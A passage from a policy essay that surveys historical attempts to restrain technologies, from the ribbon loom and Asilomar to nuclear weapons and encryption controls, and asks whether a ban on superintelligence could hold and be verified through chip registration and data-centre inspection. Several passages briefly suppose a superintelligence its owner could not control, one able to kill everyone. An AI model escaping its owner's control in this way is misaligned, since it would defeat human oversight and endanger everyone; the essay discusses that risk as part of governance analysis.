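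The researchers looked for cases of restraint, so the length of their list does not show how common restraint is. Fourteen cases would be impressive out of twenty serious attempts to stop a valuable technology, but not out of two thousand. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to list the attempts without knowing how each one ended. The list may also be too short, since people forget abandoned projects, as Maas warned. Still, comparing places that restrained a technology with places that did not can help show what made the difference.

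Estimates of a technology's value also need care, because the people who decide whether to use it may gain little of that value. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and saved 100,000 to a million lives by making vaccines available sooner. But the boards that review medical research had little reason to approve them, because people would blame a board if a volunteer died and give it little credit for an earlier vaccine. Manufacturers might not have earned much more either, since demand would have been about as high two months later.

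Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The benefits to society were huge, but he cannot tell whether anyone stood to gain closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the studies show strong resistance to temptation.

### Guilds and labour-saving machines

Before the Industrial Revolution, European rulers often blocked machines that threatened craftsmen's jobs. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this period the "technology trap". In an interview, Aviva Investors' *The Technology Trap* (2019), he explains that monarchs sided against inventors and with the craft guilds, associations of master craftsmen who held a legal monopoly on their trade. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer feared that a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day instead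 of 20 would ruin one or two hundred others.

The most famous example, William Lee's knitting machine, is doubtful. In the traditional story, which *William Lee and the Stocking Knitting Frame* follows, the Englishman invented the machine in 1589, and Elizabeth I and then James I refused to support him because unemployed hand-knitters might riot. But Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) treats the refusals as a story and finds no document that mentions Lee before a partnership agreement of June 1600. In a later history quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019), Elizabeth was disappointed because the machine made woollen stockings instead of silk ones.

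Lee had other problems. His partner was arrested over a plot in 1603 and executed. The first machine reportedly knitted only 8 stitches to the inch, while surviving stockings from the period have 15 to 25. Even in the traditional story, both monarchs refused Lee a patent, which would have given him a monopoly, but did not ban the machine. England had about 700 frames by 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714. This looks more like a complicated machine spreading slowly at first than a prohibition.

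The ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, is a better example of restraint. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted in Wiser Today (2011), dates its invention to Danzig in 1579 and writes that the city council reportedly had the inventor secretly drowned. Somebody reinvented it in the Netherlands 25 years later, again against stiff resistance. Weavers in Basel built their own version around 1670 and finally gained an advantage over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. Prussian guild members still stigmatised people who worked on such looms in 1749, when the royal edict *Daß sämtlichen Posamentier-Gewercken in denen Königl. Preußischen Landen* allowed ribbon-makers to use them and ordered the stigma to end.

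Guilds could block a machine only where a government enforced their privileges. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes how rulers protected guilds in return for taxes, loans and political support. Businesses escaped guild restrictions by moving. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small areas without guilds. The Rhineland was divided among many small states, so a businessman whose local guild objected to English textile machines could get a factory permit from a neighboring state.

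In England and the Low Countries, rulers gradually stopped enforcing guild privileges. Ogilvie attributes this to parliaments limiting the sale of privileges, rich outsiders wanting to enter the protected trades, and governments finding better ways to tax and borrow. *Book review*, an essay on Frey's book, adds that competition between states made governments more tolerant of innovation. By 1812, Parliament was sending thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who were smashing machines in English workshops (Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* tells their story). But FEPS's *Automation* reports that at the start of the nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria was still blocking new factories in Vienna and banning imports of new technology.

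Historians disagree about how much guilds held back technology overall. In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of the ribbon loom, Pfister (2008) accepts that guilds opposed new machines in some circumstances but warns against overgeneralising from this. Ogilvie agrees that some guilds adopted or even invented new techniques, but concludes from regional comparisons that guilds' net effect was negative.

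Barnett and colleagues attribute most successful restraint to good substitutes or slow payoffs, but neither explains why the ribbon loom was held back. The older looms were a poor substitute, and a weaver with the new one could make more ribbon immediately. A determinist who expected someone in Europe to build the machine within thirty years of its suppression would have been right, but individual territories went without it for much longer, even though their neighbours were profiting from it. The restraint eventually failed because no authority governed all the places where people could weave ribbon.

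### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. They expected this to transform research and perhaps medicine, but some worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the committee. The letter had no legal force, but scientists largely complied.

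The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. They required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Scientists working with the company Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and diabetics could buy it from 1982.

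The determinist reply holds here, because any commercial product was years away and a delay of a few months cost businesses almost nothing. But the scientists stopped despite their curiosity and professional competition, even though each of them risked losing a discovery to a rival who ignored the letter. It helped that only a few laboratories could do the work, and that a scientist who defied the letter would have needed the same colleagues to approve their grants and publications.

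Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a pause can work when the researchers want one and know what would end it. It does not show that they would have accepted a permanent ban, since most of them wanted to resume the experiments and agreed to precautions partly so that they could.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries then outlawed cloning a person, including Britain in 2001. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal law against cloning a person, though some states ban it. In the thirty years since Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

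Safety explains part of this. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. They had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogates to obtain two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with people would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps sick children, and would probably lose the right to practise even where no law forbade it.

The delay in benefits that Barnett and colleagues cite does apply to countries, since a government that cloned its best scientists would wait at least twenty years for results. It matters less to private customers, who would get what they paid for as soon as the child was born. People already pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead pet, and a few grieving or very rich people would presumably pay far more for a cloned child. But most people who cannot conceive have good substitutes in fertility treatment, donors and adoption,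 so the market for cloning is small, and law, stigma and medical danger have been enough to suppress it.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants can inherit, has come closer to use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

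He Jiankui, working largely in secret, violated the norm against editing embryos, but the norm survived. His violation led to tighter laws instead of a race to copy it. The editing also offered the parents very little. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from passing it on by treating their sperm before fertilisation.

Most other couples who carry a serious genetic disease also have a good substitute for editing, because they can create several embryos and implant one without the disease. Editing would offer something unique only to the rare couples who cannot produce a healthy embryo, or to parents who wanted a taller or cleverer child. Nobody yet knows how to edit embryos for height or intelligence safely, and the benefits would take decades to appear.

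In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing commercially, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Both proposed to study safety before attempting a pregnancy. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company could look for a country with weaker rules, as the textile manufacturers of the Rhineland did. The determinist reply explains the restraint so far, but it also implies that the restraint will weaken if editing becomes safe and useful.

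### Nuclear power

Cost has restrained nuclear power in the United States. No federal law forbids new reactors, and existing ones produce about a fifth of the country's electricity. But *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's study of nuclear power for AI Impacts, describes almost a "de facto moratorium" on new reactors. Of the reactors begun after 1978, the United States has completed only two, both started in 2013 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

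Opposition to nuclear power began with local protests, one of which defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964. Similar protests grew into national organisations. These never persuaded Congress to ban nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended to make nuclear power unaffordable or whether regulators had no incentive to control costs.

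Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, attributes the rise in nuclear costs to policy choices, because some other countries avoided it. AIER (2026), a critique by free-market economists, attributes the rise partly to technological complexity and says the industry has promised more than it has delivered. If AIER is right, some of what looks like restraint happened because nuclear power was too expensive to sell.

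Heninger estimates that the country gave up savings of $16 billion a year by holding back nuclear power. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the estimate supposes that a fifth of that came from nuclear plants instead of coal, at $20 less per megawatt-hour. The $20 assumes that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of their own. Even on that assumption, replacing natural gas would save almost nothing. At actual American prices, a power company that chose gas over a new reactor was not giving up any profit.

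The public had more to gain. Heninger estimates that replacing that much coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion of climate damage, and that replacing gas would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of damage. Power companies would earn nothing from these benefits. The substitutes argument therefore holds for the companies that decide what to build, but for the people who breathed its smoke, coal was a much worse substitute.

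Policy also affected how attractive the alternatives to nuclear power were. American gas generation has more than tripled since 2000 while nuclear generation has stayed constant, and Pielke attributes much of the difference to unequal federal regulation. Gas plants are also cheap to build, so their owners need to borrow less.

Other countries used outright prohibition. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident. Germany responded to Fukushima by phasing out its plants, and closed the last in April 2023. According to research that Heninger cites, closing half of them cost Germany $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year,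 while avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth only $0.2 billion. France, with similar access to the technology, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Voters and governments can evidently decide whether a country uses a valuable technology, at least when the country can burn other fuels or import electricity.

American restraint on nuclear power is now weakening, partly because of AI. Technology companies that need electricity for data centres are among the main backers of a nuclear revival, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Congress introduced subsidies in 2022, the Trump administration has expanded them, and in May 2025 the president ordered reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline* reports that the chemical company Dow and the reactor developer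 X-energy have cleared an environmental review for four advanced reactors in Texas.

The revival has opponents. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weaker regulation could expose the public to more radiation, and the Carnegie Endowment expects local resistance if communities bear the risks and receive few of the benefits. Reactors also take years to build, so the revival has not yet produced much electricity. But it shows a weakness in restraining a technology by making it expensive, because rules that made nuclear power unprofitable for an ordinary utility may not deter a buyer who urgently needs electricity and can pay more for it.

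### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger's companion study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year by mid-century. Known risks include shifts in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. Stopping might also be dangerous once the world relied on the method.

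Scientists first restrained solar geoengineering by avoiding the subject, and before 2006 they published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo with an article, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than fifty a year. Outdoor experiments remained difficult. British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon in 2012. Harvard researchers wanted to release a small amount of mineral dust in the stratosphere. They dropped a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after environmental groups and the Saami, an indigenous people, objected, and they abandoned the project in 2024.

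Neither experiment would have measurably changed the climate. Katharine Ricke, a geoengineering researcher quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), said people's well-founded anxiety was about what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next". Opponents say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but their opposition prevents the research that might show whether it is.

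These norms have less influence over people who don't need research grants or the respect of climate scientists. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* recounts how Luke Iseman, founder of the start-up Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. The amounts were far too small to cool the planet, but Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. A better-funded company, Stardust, said in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million to develop its own particles and equipment. Deployment on a useful scale, unlike Iseman's balloon releases, would need a fleet of aircraft that governments could easily see.

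Opinion among scientists may also be changing. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) describes growing interest in the idea as climate forecasts worsen. However, more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. If they are right, the world has given up nothing valuable, contrary to Heninger's estimate of trillions.

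The determinist reply partly holds. Cutting emissions is a substitute, but Heninger thinks it would cost far more. Particles would cool the planet within months or a few years, but most of the damage they would prevent is decades away. The gain to any single country is also modest. Heninger puts it at around $10 billion a year for a large country, about 0.03% of American national income. A government can easily forgo that to avoid blame for the next drought. It might decide differently if a heatwave killed millions of its citizens.

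### What Korzekwa thinks applies to AI

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. For example, a pharmaceutical company that infected volunteers without permission would risk much more than a fine, because doctors and regulators might refuse to deal with it again. He also thinks scientists have the most influence early in a technology's development, and that a memorable accident can shape opinion for decades even if it kills few people.

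He is less sure how much of this applies to AI. The taboo on geoengineering kept a small field from growing, but AI is already a large field, and many people have built careers in it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, while a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. Developers also expect to capture a larger share of AI's value than a power company could capture of the value of clean air. Stigma and higher costs would therefore deter them less, and a ban would have to rely more on penalties.

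Another of his lessons is that restricting the use of a technology slows its development, because builders learn by building. At Vogtle, costs fell sharply between the third reactor and the fourth, according to AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*. A country that stops building reactors loses such savings, and the high price then discourages anyone from starting again. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether this would happen with AI. A company could still learn a lot by using an unreleased model to help design the next one.

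Korzekwa's most serious doubt is about how often a ban can fail and still be worthwhile. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one, so preventing most plants prevents most of the harm. He Jiankui broke the rule against editing embryos, but the direct risk fell on three children, and governments had time to strengthen their laws. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, a ban that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

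## Weapons and strategic technologies under rivalry

Germany lost money and lives by closing its nuclear plants, but the closures did not leave it open to attack. A government that gives up a weapon or an industrial lead may also fall behind a rival, so these cases are a harder test of whether a ban on AI could last.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the best-known example of a country that supposedly gave up a superior weapon. Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese matchlock guns in the 1540s, and by the 1590s about three in ten Japanese soldiers carried a gun. In a 1979 book, Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then returned to the sword and lived almost entirely without guns for more than 200 years. He believed this proved that people can control technology. In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted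 that a long peace in a closed feudal country could prove such a general claim.

Japanese historians reject the story itself, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified the country, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons in 1588, but his officials focused mainly on swords because he wanted to separate warriors from everyone else. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for protecting their crops. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, five times as many as its warriors owned. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. One estimate puts the national total at 150,000 to 200,000.

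The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, controlled the making and use of guns. Gunsmiths at Nagahama, one of the main centres, needed official approval for their sales, and the government paid them a stipend whether or not they made anything. Output at Sakai, another centre, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to at most about 500 a year around 1700. Alexander Astroth, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021), partly defends Perrin by arguing that the shoguns deliberately ended gun manufacturing and innovation, and that these did not simply fade because of peace. Manufacturing did not end completely, since local gunsmiths went on supplying villages, but innovation nearly did. The Japanese knew about the flintlock by 1643 but never adopted it.

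Villages also controlled guns closely. Enomoto describes one that took a man's gun away because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to somebody they trusted. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, which they followed in nearly all uprisings.

Dafoe's account of Japanese gunmakers being paid not to make guns is partly true, but the skill did not disappear. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, lists a 250-year Tokugawa firearms ban among his examples of restraint, but no such ban existed. It is more accurate to say that Japan regulated guns and stopped improving them.

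Even Japan's restraint on guns depended on isolation, and it lasted as long as one government ruled everyone who could have exploited better ones. Japan fought no major foreign war between the 1590s and the nineteenth century. The shogun could punish any lord who rearmed, and he had a selfish reason to do so because poorly armed lords could not overthrow him. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate had to let the lords buy modern weapons, and some of them overthrew it in 1868.

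### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing and producing biological weapons and would destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Both superpowers had advanced biological capabilities by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). Secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale (*Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology).

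Historians disagree about Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to convince those countries, misleadingly, that such weapons were not worth having. He was also being heavily criticized for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. If the first explanation is right, the United States gave up a weapon it could do without, since it still had a nuclear arsenal to deter attack, to keep it from countries that would have gained more from it. Germs also act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops.

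The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the prohibition to every country that joined, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989.

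The Soviet biological weapons program is strong evidence that a large state can break a ban without inspections for well over a decade. But the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage over the United States by cheating, because American nuclear weapons would have deterred a biological attack. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no such protection against a rival that cheated.

The Soviets also misread American restraint. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about their own programme. In an assurance game, a country gains little trust by holding back if its rival cannot see that it has.

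The 1993 treaty against chemical weapons improved on the biological weapons treaty by providing for inspections, but they did not make cheating impossible. SIPRI (2026), the yearbook summary of a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that 193 countries have joined and that the last declared stockpiles were destroyed in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but still used such weapons several times from 2014 onwards. Investigators proved the violations, but other members could not make the Syrian government comply.

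### Nuclear weapons

The United States started its atomic bomb programme for fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to having a bomb, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July. By then it had other reasons to continue, since it had spent most of the money and was still at war with Japan.

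In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority with the power to inspect. Under the plan, the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was already building a bomb, wanted them to disarm first. It tested its first bomb in 1949.

Governments did better at limiting how many other countries built nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were about six in 1970, counting Israel, and there are nine today. Kennedy was answering a question about banning nuclear tests, and he made his forecast conditional with the words "unless we are successful", though people often cite it as a forecast that failed. Five months later, the United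 States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The low number is therefore partly the result Kennedy hoped to achieve.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If nine countries have the bomb, roughly three quarters of those efforts ended without a lasting arsenal. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and the white minority government prepared to give up power.

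Many of these countries had less need for their own bomb because an ally had promised to protect them or the threat had receded. Ukraine is a harder case. By 1996 it had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. It had never had full control over launching them, and keeping them would have been expensive and isolating. But Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, and any government considering a similar deal will now take that into account.

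Protection by an ally also looks less dependable than it did. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that Germany and other European countries want arrangements with France and Britain to supplement their American ones. France has ordered an increase in its number of warheads.

Limits on existing arsenals have largely collapsed. The nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising because countries are deploying new warheads faster while the United States and Russia dismantle old ones more slowly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 after fifteen years. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump did not try to negotiate a successor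 and turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this "useful but woefully insufficient" because the same countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

The effort to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons is also under strain. In May 2026 a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and SIPRI concludes that the attacks led to the end of continuous international monitoring there. This made it harder to find out what remained of Iran's programme. Even so, no country has become a nuclear state since North Korea's first test in 2006,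 a better record than that of the treaties on the size of arsenals.

### British textile machinery

To protect its industrial lead, Britain banned the export of tools for making wool and silk in 1750 and of cotton and linen machinery in 1774. Other laws were meant to stop skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. Barnett and colleagues cite the export ban as a failure, because people smuggled the designs out and other countries built industries with them.

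Emigrants and visitors carried much of the design of British textile machinery abroad from memory. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island for investors who had failed to make such machines work. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812 and then recreated the power loom with a mechanic's help. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799.

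Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, about 21 years before Slater's version was working in America. The law explains only part of that gap, since the American War of Independence took up eight of those years and America had few experienced mechanics. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and repealed the remaining ban on exporting machinery in 1843, by which time British machine makers wanted foreign customers.

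The case provides little evidence about whether countries could jointly forgo a technology, because Britain was using the machines as fast as it could build them and every other country had a reason to copy them. The case is more relevant to export controls, such as the American controls on AI chips.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys. A computer that tried a million per second would find the right one in about six days on average. Each additional bit would double the time, so a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

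In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Barnett and colleagues write that the US government prosecuted developers, but it never charged Zimmermann, and it dropped his case in 1996 after a three-year investigation. Meanwhile, supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer.

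The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the government obtain the keys. Few people wanted one, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could defeat the government's access. The administration had announced the chip in 1993 and had abandoned it by 1996. Barnett and colleagues say that American efforts collapsed within five years, which is true of the chip, but the main export controls on encryption lasted until 2000. Until then, many foreigners used web browsers with deliberately weakened encryption.

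By the end, American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, online shops needed secure payments, and a federal appeals panel had ruled that source code could count as protected speech. The government was trying to keep foreigners from getting encryption software, which was unusually hard to control because Americans could legally use it at home, one person could write it, and it cost nothing to copy.

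### How the cases compare

| | Guns in Japan | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Textile machinery | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the advantage | Small in peacetime, large against foreigners | Disputed | Very large | Large, but commercial | Large for privacy and trade |
| Substitute | Swords and older guns, until 1853 | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | An ally's protection, for some states | Hand work or imported British yarn | None of similar strength |
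| Visibility of the work | High in gunmaking towns, lower in villages | Low | High for most fuel production | Low for knowledge, high for mills | Almost none |
| Cost of entry | Low | Fairly low | Very high | Moderate | Almost nothing |
| Capable actors | Many smiths, under one government | Dozens of states | Very few in 1945, dozens now | Several countries | Anyone with a computer and the skill |
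| Outcome | Guns regulated, designs frozen for about 200 years | United States stopped, Soviet Union cheated | Nine nuclear states | Copied abroad within decades | Main controls lifted in 2000 |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, several of which occur together. But the two controls that failed most completely covered knowledge that a single traveller or programmer could carry across a border. Nuclear weapons offered a greater advantage than either, yet they spread more slowly, because making the fuel takes large plants and years of work. This counts against the claim of Barnett and colleagues that the size of the advantage decides whether a control holds. How hard the technology is to make seems to matter at least as much.

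### Stopping the first builder and limiting the spread

None of the five is a clear case of a state giving up an advantage it considered decisive. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones. The shoguns faced no foreign enemy, and most countries that abandoned nuclear programmes had protection or little prospect of winning a war with a few bombs. Ukraine comes closest, but it lacked full control of the weapons it gave up. The United States did decline to use a decisive advantage. It was the only nuclear power for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although some people urged it to threaten war.

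States have left some weapons unbuilt. Maas points out that the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got beyond the drawing board. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. But a country that could already destroy its enemy's cities would have gained little from Teller's bomb, which could have destroyed a continent.

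Non-proliferation can succeed if most countries abstain, but preventing a weapon from being built at all requires every country to abstain. Suppose that 35 countries could build a weapon and that each independently has a 75% chance of abstaining. On average, about nine will build it, which is roughly the number that have built nuclear weapons. The chance that none will is 0.75<sup>35</sup>, or about 1 in 24,000. For a 90% chance that nobody builds the weapon, each country would need about a 99.7% chance of abstaining.

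That calculation treats each decision as independent, which makes prevention look harder than it is. The Soviet Union hurried to build a bomb because the United States had one, China's bomb influenced India's decision, and Pakistan was responding to India. If the first country had not built a bomb, some of the others would have had much less reason to build one. A ban that held at the beginning would therefore be easier to maintain than the calculation suggests, but it would collapse faster once anyone broke it.

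Governments created most nuclear arms control treaties and institutions after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when they already knew that the weapons worked and what they did to a city. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence are asking governments to act without such a demonstration.

### Where frontier AI fits

A superintelligence that obeyed its owner could be worth more than the American nuclear monopoly of 1945, because it might also design weapons, run an economy and improve itself. In that case, history offers little hope for a ban. But if its owner could not control it, it would be more like a biological weapon that infects the army that releases it, and governments have given up such weapons more readily. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons suggests that governments can try to change how rivals value a weapon. An American president who believed superintelligence was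 uncontrollable would have an easier time persuading rivals than Nixon did, because the message would be sincere.

Whether a state has a substitute for banned AI depends on what it wants the AI for. Businesses could keep the models they have, and a nuclear-armed country could rely on its missiles to deter a rival that broke the ban, much as the United States did after renouncing biological weapons in 1969. This protection would fail if a superintelligence could locate submarines or disable missiles before launch. Countries without nuclear weapons would depend on an ally's promise, and several of them now trust such promises less.

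AI development is easier to detect than germ research or ordinary programming because a frontier data centre is about as hard to hide as a plant that makes bomb fuel. But inspectors who find a data centre may not know what it is running, just as inspectors at a vaccine laboratory may not know whether it also grows anthrax. A training run also produces no signal comparable to the tremors from a nuclear test, which instruments can detect thousands of miles away.

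The high cost of entry is the clearest support for an AI ban today but the least dependable in future. The American bomb project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Frontier AI is also too expensive for most organisations. But bomb fuel is still difficult to make after eighty years, while the computation needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. Unlike a bomb, a finished model can also be copied, as encryption software can, so someone who steals one can run as many copies as they have chips for.

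There are few capable developers, which makes a ban much more likely to hold. If six developers could build a superintelligence and each had an independent 75% chance of abstaining, the chance that none would build it is about 18%. With 35 developers, it is almost zero. Even with six, a 90% chance that none would build it requires each to have about a 98% chance of abstaining. The number of capable developers will grow as costs fall.

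Maas adds another reason for caution. States have found it easier to abandon technologies that a single institution controlled, that took many uncertain steps to develop and that earned nothing until they were finished. Nobody could sell an unfinished atomic bomb, but AI companies sell each model while they build the next, so their sales partly fund work towards superintelligence. A ban that let them keep selling current models would be easier for them to accept, but it would leave them with the income, staff and data centres needed to break it.

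## Whether a ban could be enforced

A ban that let companies keep selling their current models would leave huge numbers of advanced chips running in data centres. Someone would have to check that nobody used those chips to train a forbidden model. This is much easier while training one takes thousands of chips than it would be if a few dozen were enough.

### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A leading chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, so rules on these chips would not affect phones or laptops, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out. Someone could connect hundreds of weaker chips instead, but limited memory and slow communication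 between the chips would make them much less useful than their combined speed suggests.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. They use a great deal of electricity and give off heat that satellites can photograph in infrared, and their builders buy specialised equipment from suppliers whom investigators can question. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, in their explanation of Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. But the owners of those data centres have had little reason to hide them so far, and a ban would give some owners a reason to do so.

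Inspectors would need access to the data centres of cloud companies, other businesses and governments, as well as those of the well-known AI companies. The leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

### Registration, limits and inspection

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI covers any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Enforcement would work roughly like this:

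1. Within 120 days, each country would find all such clusters, move them to declared sites and register their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days.
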